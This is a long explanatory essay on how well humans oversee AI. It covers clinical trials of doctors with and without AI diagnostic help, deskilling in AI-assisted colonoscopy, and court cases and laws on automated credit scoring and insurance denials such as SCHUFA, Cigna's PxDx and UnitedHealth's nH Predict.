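A diagnosis is harder to check than a report on an image, because the doctor may have to repeat much of the reasoning to see whether it is right. In 2024 Ethan Goh and colleagues ran an early randomised trial with 50 physicians and six written cases. Access to GPT-4 hardly improved the physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model scored much higher on its own. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in *Nature Medicine*, gives the scores as 74% for physicians with ordinary reference materials, 76% for those who could also use GPT-4, and 92% for GPT-4 alone. The trial's statistical estimate put the model 16 percentage points ahead of the physicians without access to it.

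AI helped doctors more in a recent trial with kidney cases. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 97 doctors, most of them kidney specialists, to diagnose difficult written cases with or without suggestions from GPT-5. Doctors could name up to three diagnoses per case, and these included the right one in 37.2% of answers without AI and 57.5% with it. GPT-5 alone reached 77.1%.

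The doctors with AI answered each case before seeing GPT-5's suggestion, so the researchers could count how often they changed their answers. In 178 answers, the doctor was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right. The doctor switched to a correct answer in 85 of these and stayed wrong in the other 93. If the doctors had instead been reviewing GPT-5's diagnoses and signing them, they would have replaced a correct diagnosis with a wrong one 93 times.

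Bentegeac and colleagues also report that only 1 of 69 correct first answers became wrong after an incorrect suggestion. Correct first answers made up 25.4% of all answers in the AI group, or roughly 70, so the 69 probably include many cases where GPT-5 was right and could not have misled anyone. Incorrect suggestions may therefore have changed correct answers to wrong ones more often than 1 time in 69.

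The AI group's first answers were also surprisingly poor, with only 25.4% correct, compared with 37.2% in the group without AI. These doctors may have tried less hard because they knew help was coming. The fairest measure of the benefit is therefore the 20-point difference between the groups, not the 32-point improvement within the AI group.

The same ordering appears in other trials. The last column below divides the doctors' gain from AI by the difference between the AI's score and that of unaided doctors. The trials measured different things, so scores can be compared only within a row.

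| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh, 2024 (diagnostic reasoning) | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
| Goh, 2025 (managing patients' care) | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% | 91% |
| McDuff, 2025 (ten possible diagnoses) | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% | 50% |
| Everett, 2026 (two ways of working with AI) | 75% | 82% and 85% | 90% | 47% and 67% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues (three possible diagnoses) | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% | 51% |

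In every row, doctors did better with AI than without it, but worse than the AI alone. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone found a similar pattern well beyond medicine in a 2024 meta-analysis of more than 100 experiments, published in *Nature Human Behaviour*. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat both when the person was stronger than the AI, and to fall short of the AI alone when the AI was stronger. It also did better at creating content than at making decisions. The better results for creating content may not apply to drafted radiology reports, because what matters in a report is a series of decisions about what the scan shows.

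Those experiments mostly predate current language models, but the later medical trials support their findings. Differences between the trials also suggest that how doctors and AI work together matters. Everett's two arrangements were designed for collaboration, and both closed far more of the gap than simple access to GPT-4 did in Goh's first trial, although the tasks and models also differed.

### An assistant that listens to the consultation

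In a real consultation, the doctor has to obtain the facts that a written case provides, and an AI that makes suggestions during the conversation can influence which questions the doctor asks. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested this in 260 spoken consultations between 13 Spanish family doctors and simulated patients. In 140 of them, an assistant built on GPT-4o listened and displayed possible diagnoses, questions to ask and examinations to perform.

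The doctors' three diagnoses included the right one in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% of those without it, after statistical adjustment. Consultations with the assistant took about 11% longer. One of the three researchers works for the company that makes the assistant.

The assistant also ran in the background when doctors could not see it, which gives an unusually good measure of its influence. Doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis as the assistant in 29 of the 51 consultations (57%) where they saw a wrong main suggestion, and in 19 of the 47 (40%) where the wrong suggestion was hidden. The difference of about 17 points is a better estimate than the 57% of the harm done by showing a wrong suggestion, though it could be due to chance (p = 0.09).

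The assistant seemed to help most on the hardest quarter of cases, where accuracy rose by 44 points, and to do slight harm on the easiest quarter, where accuracy fell by 8 points. Some of this pattern is probably a statistical artefact. The researchers counted a case as hard if the doctors without AI did badly on it, and some of those doctors will have been unlucky. So the doctors with AI would look better on such cases even if the assistant did nothing.

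### MAI-DxO

In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), a system that carries out the whole diagnostic process. Language models play a panel of clinical experts, and a program called an orchestrator coordinates them. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), the system first decides what to ask about the patient's history and what matters in the physical examination. It then orders tests, considers the results and orders more if necessary, revising its hypotheses as it goes.

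Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who had reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80% and the physicians scored 47%.

Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that the 21 physicians in an earlier version of the study could not use textbooks or consult colleagues, and were too few to support broad conclusions. The new study addresses part of this criticism. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), physicians without references were right on 22% of the hard cases, so textbooks and online references added 14 points but still left them 47 points behind the AI system. The new study also includes typical emergency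 cases, which addresses the complaint that rare diseases are an unfair test for a generalist.

The physicians still worked alone, and in practice such hard cases would usually go to specialists or a team. The patients were simulated, so the study did not measure treatment or health. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where patients will talk to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with those physicians make independently.

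There is already some evidence from real patients. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing patients* (2026) describes a study, also in *Science*, that gave OpenAI's o1 model the records of patients treated in the same hospital's emergency department. At triage, the model named the exact diagnosis or something very close to it in 67.1% of 76 cases, compared with 55.3% for physicians. It worked from text, without images. OpenAI has long since replaced o1.

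Newer models have probably widened the gap. The Ukrainian journalist Сизов (2026) notes in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* that much of MAI-DxO's improvement came from stronger underlying models, and that the orchestrator added more. A physician who could usefully correct last year's system may therefore judge the current one poorly.

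If an AI system is right 83% of the time, a physician's review makes the diagnoses less accurate unless the physician corrects a share of the wrong diagnoses that is nearly five times the share of right diagnoses they change to wrong ones (0.83 ÷ 0.17 ≈ 4.9). A generalist who would have been right on about a third of the same cases is unlikely to meet that standard by comparing the AI's diagnosis with their own.

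### A physician who must approve the plan

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett et al., 2025) describes Google's test of g-AMIE, a system in which a physician has to approve everything the AI proposes before the patient sees it. g-AMIE interviews the patient by text but may not give a diagnosis or individual advice, and a second AI agent checks each message for breaches of this rule. The system then writes a clinical note, with a list of possible diagnoses and a plan, and drafts a message to the patient. Later, a physician reads the note alongside the full transcript, can edit any part of the note, and either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

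Actors played the patients in 60 scenarios. For comparison, a group of early-career physicians and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants did the same interviews and paperwork under the same rules. The physicians who reviewed the notes had a median of 12 years' experience. They did not know whether a person or an AI had written each note, and the researchers told them to act as if they were responsible for the patient.

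| Who wrote the note | Right diagnosis listed first | Scenarios where the reviewer's edits improved the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| g-AMIE | 81.7% | 4 of 60 |
| Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | 63.3% | 10 of 60 |
| Early-career physicians | 53.3% | 12 of 60 |

The reviewers improved the weakest notes most often, as the formula predicts. Their edits to g-AMIE's notes improved the diagnosis in 4 scenarios and worsened it in 13. Automation bias cannot easily explain this, because the reviewers didn't know which notes came from an AI, and they erred by changing good diagnoses. They also weren't careless, since they judged that, on average, 40% of the sections needed edits that were probably clinically relevant.

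Some of the 13 may not have mattered to a patient. The reviewers often shortened g-AMIE's notes by deleting its reasons for the diagnoses, and the independent physicians who did the grading may have marked down the shorter versions. But those graders also judged the reviewer's final decision appropriate in only half of g-AMIE's scenarios, and their most common complaint was that the reviewer had not edited the note properly.

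Physicians spent about 40% less time reviewing a g-AMIE note than physicians in an earlier study spent on a full text consultation. Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that the set-up does not match existing practice and probably underestimates what clinicians can do. With experience, reviewers might learn which parts of the notes to leave unchanged.

### What a weaker diagnostician can check

A physician who is worse than the AI at diagnosis can still know things that it doesn't. g-AMIE asked about only 64% of the warning symptoms that examiners considered important, so its diagnoses were sometimes based on incomplete interviews. A reviewer who notices that nobody asked a patient with back pain about numbness in the legs can call and ask. The patient may also look much sicker than the transcript suggests, or may have told a nurse something that was never recorded.

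Reviewers can also catch plain contradictions. If the transcript mentions a rash after penicillin and the plan prescribes amoxicillin, a related drug, anyone with basic medical training can see the problem. Reviewers in the Google study were able to remove invented details from some notes because they had the transcript beside the note. A physician who receives only a polished summary can't make this check, and one who rarely examines patients may gradually lose the skill for it.

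A physician can also check whether the plan would keep the patient safe if the diagnosis is wrong. An AI may correctly judge indigestion more likely than a heart attack for a patient with chest pain, but sending the patient home could still be dangerous. One of the most common edits in the Google study was to add an escalation, such as a warning that the patient might need hospital care. Language models may need this kind of help. HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports a study in which the models were accurate at final diagnoses but weaker at listing the alternatives. The NOHARM benchmark tested 31 models on real requests for specialist advice, and their recommendations could have caused severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases.

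People do not necessarily reason better than AI about treatment, though, just because they are more used to making the decision. In the *Science* study, o1 scored 89% on tests of managing patients' care and physicians scored 34%. The Google reviewers' edits did not clearly improve g-AMIE's plans, even though the plans covered only 38.5% of the recommended next steps and had more room for improvement than the diagnoses. A physician's input is therefore more reliable when it adds a fact about the particular patient than when it relies on a general sense of what doctors usually do.

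The patient's wishes are facts of this kind. Two people with the same cancer and the same chance of benefit may reasonably choose differently about chemotherapy, and even a perfectly accurate diagnosis doesn't reveal which one would rather spend the time at home. An AI can ask them, and the patient actors in the Google study rated g-AMIE higher than the clinicians for listening and empathy. But the patient may say something different to a doctor they have known for ten years, and someone has to make sure the patient has agreed to the plan the doctor signs.

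When a physician simply disagrees with the AI's diagnosis, overwriting it is often the wrong response. Suppose an AI attributes breathlessness to heart failure and the physician suspects a blood clot in the lungs. If the AI is usually right, replacing its answer with the physician's will usually make the record less accurate. The physician could instead leave the diagnosis in place and order a scan to distinguish the two conditions. The scan costs money and exposes the patient to radiation, but it shows which diagnosis is right and may prevent the wrong treatment.

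## Colonoscopy: whether doctors who use AI keep their skill

A doctor who reviews an AI's output has to be able to do the task without it. Many of the doctors in the studies above learned their work before they had AI, and they may lose some of that ability once AI does part of the job. Researchers call this deskilling. The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, where clinics already measure how much doctors find and can measure it again with the AI switched off.

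### Finding polyps with AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a flexible tube with a camera through the large bowel, then slowly withdraws it while searching the lining for small growths called polyps. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer, so the doctor removes them. The usual measure of performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* (Altal, Jadallah and colleagues, 2026) cites research linking each percentage-point increase in this rate to about 3% fewer cancers between examinations, and an estimate that doctors miss about a quarter of adenomas.

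The AI analyses the live video and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp. The doctor still steers the camera and decides what to remove, and the software can't mark a polyp that stays hidden behind a fold.

Detection usually rises while the AI is on. *Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review, describes a meta-analysis of 28 randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 20% in relative terms and cut missed adenomas by 55%. The gains may be smaller where doctors already find many adenomas. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* (Hsu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 1,356 participants at such centres, which found a significant increase only in an exploratory subgroup, and mostly in tiny adenomas. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz,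 Gawron and McKee, 2026) notes that studies of everyday practice have generally shown no benefit.

### The Polish study

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied colonoscopies done with the AI off. The 19 doctors, at four Polish centres, had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of almost 28 years' experience. The centres introduced a polyp detector made by Olympus in November and December 2021. From then on, they used the AI or left it off at random, according to the date of the examination.

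The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre, when doctors were still getting used to AI. The detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. Subtracting the published "before" counts from the totals gives the result for each centre.

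| Centre | Before AI | Without AI, after its introduction | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% (58 of 197) | 21.0% (33 of 157) | −8.4 |
| 2 | 21.7% (43 of 198) | 20.9% (23 of 110) | −0.8 |
| 3 | 39.7% (79 of 199) | 27.6% (53 of 192) | −12.1 |
| 4 | 22.9% (46 of 201) | 19.0% (36 of 189) | −3.8 |

Detection fell at every centre, but by very different amounts. Without Centre 3, the overall drop would be 4.5 percentage points and could be due to chance. The detection rate fell by 15.1 points among the five female doctors and by 2.9 points among the 14 male doctors. The number of advanced adenomas found, the kind most likely to become cancer, stayed at about 6 per 100 examinations, but these are too rare for the study to rule out a modest decline.

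Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News, in comments that The Hospitalist published, that the drop "points to a genuine change in behavior". If they are right, the doctors probably changed how they worked rather than lost ability. They averaged only about 40 AI-assisted examinations each in the period the study counted, which seems too few to erase decades of practice. They may have searched less attentively once they were used to AI assistance. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less over the image when AI was on.

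In a letter with the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a more favourable interpretation, "skill reallocation". Doctors who can rely on the AI to spot polyps may put more effort into exposing the whole bowel lining or deciding what to do about each polyp. Van de Sande and colleagues consider this shift harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. In their reply, the Polish researchers call their own study hypothesis-generating.

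### Other explanations for the drop

After AI was introduced, the date of a patient's colonoscopy randomly determined whether doctors used it, but patients were not randomly divided between the periods before and after its introduction. The later patients were slightly younger (a median of 59 instead of 62), and younger people have fewer adenomas. The age difference can't explain much of the drop in detection, though. Doctors found adenomas in 14.8% of patients under 60 and 35.6% of older ones, so even if the share of older patients had fallen by 5 percentage points, the overall rate would have dropped by only about 1 point. The later group also included more men, who tend to have more adenomas. Adjusting for age and sex left the result almost unchanged.

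A heavier workload is another possible explanation, since hurried doctors may find less. The centres did 795 of these examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI. The researchers had no record of how long each doctor spent withdrawing the camera. But total workload may have grown much less than the number of examinations in the study. Poland had suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity for patients on their waiting lists, so the extra patients partly replaced screening patients whom the study did not count. A busy day also does not necessarily lower detection. In *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection*, an analysis of 1,700 colonoscopies in Montreal, doctors without AI found adenomas about as often in their fourth to seventh examinations of the day as in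 their first three.

The change in patients is harder to rule out as an explanation. People who had been on a waiting list may have had less worrying symptoms and fewer adenomas, and the reason for the examination is missing from the records in 35% of the earlier cases and 40% of the later ones.

A trial of the same device found that it raised detection by about 20%, so with the same patients and equally careful doctors, the detection rate in examinations with AI should have been about 34%. It was 25.3%, lower than the doctors had achieved without AI a few months earlier. One explanation is that the later patients had fewer adenomas. If so, a 20% improvement on the later rate without AI, 22.4%, would give about 27%, close to the actual figure. The other is that the doctors had become less careful even when the AI was on. Budzyń and colleagues favour an explanation of this kind and add that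 it could affect randomised trials. If doctors who are used to AI do worse without it, detection in the control groups will be lower than it was in ordinary practice before AI, and AI will seem more helpful than it is.

The study included no centres without AI, whose data over the same six months could have shown whether detection was falling anyway.

### Later studies

A Norwegian trial followed 13 doctors before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) analysed 5,013 examinations and counted those in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

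| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 previous colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after using AI than before. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The adjusted Polish figure, 0.69, is below that range, so a loss of the same size is unlikely among these six doctors. They had also used AI far more, in about 180 examinations each.

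However, the AI had not improved the experienced doctors' detection even while it was on, so they may never have relied on it. The trial also left out the smallest polyps. Pedersen and colleagues point out that they tested doctors after removing the AI, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Deskilling may therefore fade once the AI is gone, but that would not help a hospital that keeps its AI and occasionally has to work without it.

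A Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), is closer to that situation. It covers three years at a hospital that had AI in half its examination rooms. Detection without AI did not decline, and doctors who had started with high detection rates improved. But three years of ordinary experience could have hidden a small loss of skill.

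The study's two groups of patients may not have been comparable either. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, noted that doctors found 31 cancers without AI and 16 with it, in groups of 2,356 patients each, and suggested that AI distracts doctors with trivial polyps. Okumura and colleagues answered in *Reply to Henry and East* that these cancers averaged 2 centimetres across, and that the groups probably differed in ways their matching had missed. This is plausible, since a tumour of that size is hard to overlook. But if the matching failed for cancers, it may have failed for adenomas too, which weakens the study's evidence against deskilling.

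The Polish result is therefore a warning that later studies have not confirmed. Taking it seriously was reasonable, because there were already good reasons to expect such a result.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge set out those reasons in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which dealt mainly with industrial plants. Designers automate a process because they consider human operators unreliable, but they leave operators the tasks they can't work out how to automate. Operators then have to watch the machine and take over when something goes wrong. Those cases are rare and hard, and operators have lost the routine practice that would have prepared them.

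Practice matters for thinking as well as for manual control. Bainbridge argued that people recall knowledge more easily when they use it often, and that they develop it only by acting and seeing the results. The first operators of an automated plant can draw on skills from years of manual work, but their successors will not have that experience. The most reliable systems may therefore need the most training, because they give people the least practice.

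The argument fits colonoscopy only in part. Doctors still practise steering the camera in every examination, but they may get less practice at recognising a polyp without a box around it. They need that skill most for the polyps that the software misses. The argument applies more strongly to work that a machine takes over completely. For example, Vara plans to return a screening site to full human reading when its software drifts, which requires radiologists who still read normal mammograms well.

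### Trainees who never learn the skill

A trained doctor who loses a skill may recover it quickly, but a trainee who always works with AI might never acquire it, a problem sometimes called never-skilling. The trainee's lack of skill could last. Altal and colleagues cite research in which trainees' detection rates predicted their later performance and improved little after training ended.

No study has yet shown that this happens. Altal and colleagues combined five randomised trials of trainees and other less experienced doctors, in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by about 7 percentage points. None of the trials tested the doctors afterwards without AI, so they don't show whether using it teaches doctors to find adenomas on their own.

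The little evidence on how doctors trained with AI later perform without it is encouraging. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three doctors trained with AI and three trained without it. Over each doctor's first 1,000 unaided examinations, the AI-trained group found adenomas in 35.5% of examinations and the other group in 30.3%. Orzeszko and colleagues suggest that the first group had learned from frequent alerts to inspect the bowel more thoroughly.

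The 6,000 patients make this result look stronger than it is, because the comparison is between six doctors who were not randomly assigned to their training. Even if AI training had no effect, the three AI-trained doctors would be the best three of the six one time in 20. The less experienced Norwegian doctors did not get worse either, but three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations after the AI was removed, and all seven had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial. Neither study followed trainees who used AI constantly for years from the start and then had to work without it.

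### Practising without AI

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular periods with the AI switched off, and separate audits of doctors' performance with and without it. Bainbridge had similarly suggested that operators take manual control briefly in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impractical.

No trial has tested whether sessions without AI preserve doctors' detection skills. The Polish study gives some reason to doubt that they do, because its doctors still did nearly half their examinations without AI after it was introduced. If the drop in detection was deskilling, that much unaided work did not prevent it. Doctors also get little feedback from ordinary unaided examinations, since they usually never find out about the polyps they overlook.

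A clinic could provide that feedback by showing doctors recorded examinations that contain known polyps, including some the software had missed, and then telling them which ones they overlooked. Altal and colleagues cite a review in which virtual-reality training improved doctors' technical skills with real patients, but that review does not show that recorded cases would preserve doctors' ability to spot polyps.

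For trainees, some specialists propose a minimum number of colonoscopies without AI before they qualify. Altal and colleagues also suggest that trainees judge the type of polyp before they see the software's classification. This would be difficult for finding polyps, because the box appears on the live image as soon as the software detects something. Altal and colleagues call for trials that vary trainees' exposure to AI and then test everyone without it. Until someone runs one, training programmes face an awkward choice, because the less experienced doctors in Norway benefited most from AI but also have the most left to learn.

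### Whether doctors still need the skill

Some doctors think medicine can do without certain skills. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls worrying that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, surgeons could deal with many of those complications without opening the abdomen.

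The same could happen in colonoscopy if AI prevents more cancers than deskilling causes. GI & Hepatology News' *AI-assisted colonoscopy linked to higher adenoma detection* (2026) describes an analysis of American health records in which the rate of cancers between examinations was nearly half the rate in earlier practice. The study was not randomised, so other improvements may have contributed.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a doctor finds adenomas in 28% of examinations before using AI. After getting used to AI, the doctor finds them in 34% of examinations with it and 22% without it. Detection is then 6 points higher than before when the AI is on and 6 points lower when it is off, so it improves overall if the AI is on in more than half of examinations. A clinic that almost always has AI would gain nearly 6 points.

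This calculation assumes that the rate with AI stays at 34% while the doctor's own skill declines. That rate may fall too, because the doctor still has to point the camera at the right places and notice what the software misses. In Poland, the rate with AI was lower than the rate without AI had been earlier.

The argument for letting doctors lose the skill also assumes that people will notice when the software fails. If the software crashes, a clinic can postpone the examination or send the patient elsewhere. But if an update makes the software miss flat polyps, the examination will look normal, and the first sign of the failure may be a cancer years later. Surgeons could usually see the complications that Chehade worried about, and they had time to develop new ways of treating them.

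A health service could catch such a fault even if only some of its doctors kept the skill. It could have a small group regularly work without AI and check the software on recorded examinations after each update. But those doctors would need enough practice to find polyps that the software misses, and nobody yet knows how much that is.

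## Credit scores and insurance denials: when a human signature counts as a decision

A reviewer who can still check a machine's work may never do so if the employer allows one second per case. Courts and regulators have dealt with this problem mainly in lending and insurance, where people who are refused money can sue. The disputes often depend on whether a person or a machine made the decision.

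### The SCHUFA case

SCHUFA is a private German company that sells lenders scores predicting whether someone will repay a loan. It bases each score on the assumption that the person will behave like others with similar characteristics. A lender refused a loan to a woman, known in the court papers as OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and demanded that it delete entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

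Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. A company may make such decisions only if a contract requires it, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. The person is also entitled to meaningful information about the logic involved.

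If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could not have obtained that information from anyone. SCHUFA would owe her no explanation because it had decided nothing, and the lender could not give one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) closed this gap in *OQ v Land Hessen* (December 2023), which held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused the loan when a consumer's score was too low.

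Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, points out that it was far from obvious that a score is a decision, and that the judges relied on the German court's description of how lenders behave. The judges set no threshold for how heavily lenders must rely on a score, so they might rule differently on a lender that often overrules low scores.

The ruling depends on how closely lenders follow the score, whether or not their staff think about it. Suppose two banks each refuse 97 of 100 applications with low scores. At one bank a clerk refuses them without opening the files, and at the other a loan officer studies every file and usually agrees with the score. Both banks draw strongly on the score. The officer may be making better decisions than the clerk, but applicants at either bank need to know how SCHUFA reached the score to correct a mistake in it.

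In 2025 the same court strengthened this right in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, another credit agency. It ruled that such a company must explain, in terms the person can understand, the procedure and principles it actually applied. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation.

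### Cigna's PxDx

American health insurers can refuse to pay for care they consider medically unnecessary, but many states require a company doctor to review the claim first. In March 2023 ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, described how Cigna handled these reviews for routine tests and treatments. Cigna's system, PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), uses a list of the procedures the company accepts for each diagnosis. Software flagged claims that did not match the list, and a doctor then signed the denials in batches. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said.

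According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor rejected 121,000 claims in those two months, which would take about 40 hours at the average speed.

One of the rejected claims was for a $350 vitamin D test. Nick van Terheyden, a Maryland physician, had persistent bone pain, and the test confirmed that a vitamin D deficiency was the cause. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no previous deficiency, although the test was meant to find out whether he had one. An independent reviewer eventually ruled that the test had been necessary, and Cigna paid. A matching rule leaves out facts such as the patient's symptoms, which a doctor who opened the file could have used.

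The required medical review had protected some patients because it was expensive. Processing a denial could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna often found it cheaper to pay a small claim than to have a doctor reject it. PxDx removed most of that cost. When Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list in 2014, it expected to reject 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying and to save $2.4 million, or about $135 per claim.

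Patients could appeal, but Cigna estimated that only 5% would. If wrongly denied patients appeal no more often than others, appeals can correct at most 5% of wrong denials.

Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created PxDx, told ProPublica that the system cheaply identified claims the company had a right to deny. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had designed the system to speed up payment, and that the reviews did not deny anyone care because they took place after treatment. *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims* (Hilton) also quotes Cigna as saying that only a small subset of services go through PxDx. In its formal answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

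Cigna gave its fullest defence in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which each side summarises its case. It called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and said that its doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before they approved a denial. However, the software had already compared the procedure and diagnosis with the policy. A doctor who repeats the comparison might catch a software fault, but needs more information, such as the patient's notes, to spot a case like van Terheyden's.

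The patients suing Cigna won a ruling in March 2025. Their insurance plans said that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that its process met this requirement because doctors operated the system. In the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the judge rejected that reading because letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicted with the plain language of the plans. The judge added that, as alleged, doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request cannot even oversee the algorithm.

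At that stage the judge had to assume that the patients' allegations were true, so the ruling does not establish what Cigna's doctors did. The judge also dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits, because the patients had not identified plan terms that entitled them to the money. Three of the six patients lost their remaining legal claims after Cigna produced evidence that PxDx had never reviewed their insurance claims.

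By August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) proposed that the two sides argue between October 2026 and March 2027 over whether the case can proceed on behalf of all affected patients. The existing schedule set the trial for November 2027. A similar lawsuit against Cigna is under way in Connecticut.

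### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

The lawsuit against UnitedHealth concerns nH Predict, a tool from its subsidiary naviHealth that predicts how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. The plaintiffs had Medicare Advantage plans, which are private alternatives to the government's health insurance for older people. They allege that UnitedHealth used the predictions to stop paying for nursing care that patients still needed, and that it disciplined employees who didn't follow the predictions.

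UnitedHealth replies that nH Predict does not make coverage decisions. SCHUFA's defence was similar, but the American court faces a different legal question. The judge dismissed several claims because federal law overrides them, but let the contract claims continue because UnitedHealth's plan documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The plaintiffs therefore have to show that UnitedHealth broke this promise, and proving that physicians gave the tool's estimates a lot of weight may not be enough.

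Evidence about how the staff worked may settle the matter. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to produce records of how it developed and used nH Predict, what its internal AI Review Board did, and how it evaluated the people who made recommendations about care. The company does not have to hand over the source code. The evaluation records could be more revealing than the code, because a physician who is formally allowed to reject an estimate has little real authority if doing so leads to a bad evaluation.

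The order also cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. This is a good reason to examine the tool, but it does not show that the tool caused the increase or that the extra denials were wrong. The plaintiffs say in their complaint that more than 90% of appealed denials were overturned, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the 90% is not the error rate for all denials.

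The case is still at an early stage, and no court has yet decided whether nH Predict or a physician ended anyone's coverage. The same court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until September to submit expert evidence in support of a class action. According to the *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), the two sides were still arguing in August about whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence.

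### Laws that require a clinician to decide

Before SB 1120 took effect in January 2025, California already allowed only a licensed physician, or another health professional competent in the clinical issues, to deny care as medically unnecessary. SB 1120 applies this principle to AI by barring software from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. A clinician has to make that decision after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. A doctor who compares only a procedure code with a diagnosis code would not meet this standard.

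An Arizona law that took effect in July 2026 requires an insurer's medical director to review each such denial individually and to use independent medical judgement, without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation. Neither law sets a minimum time per case or a target for how many wrong recommendations a reviewer should catch.

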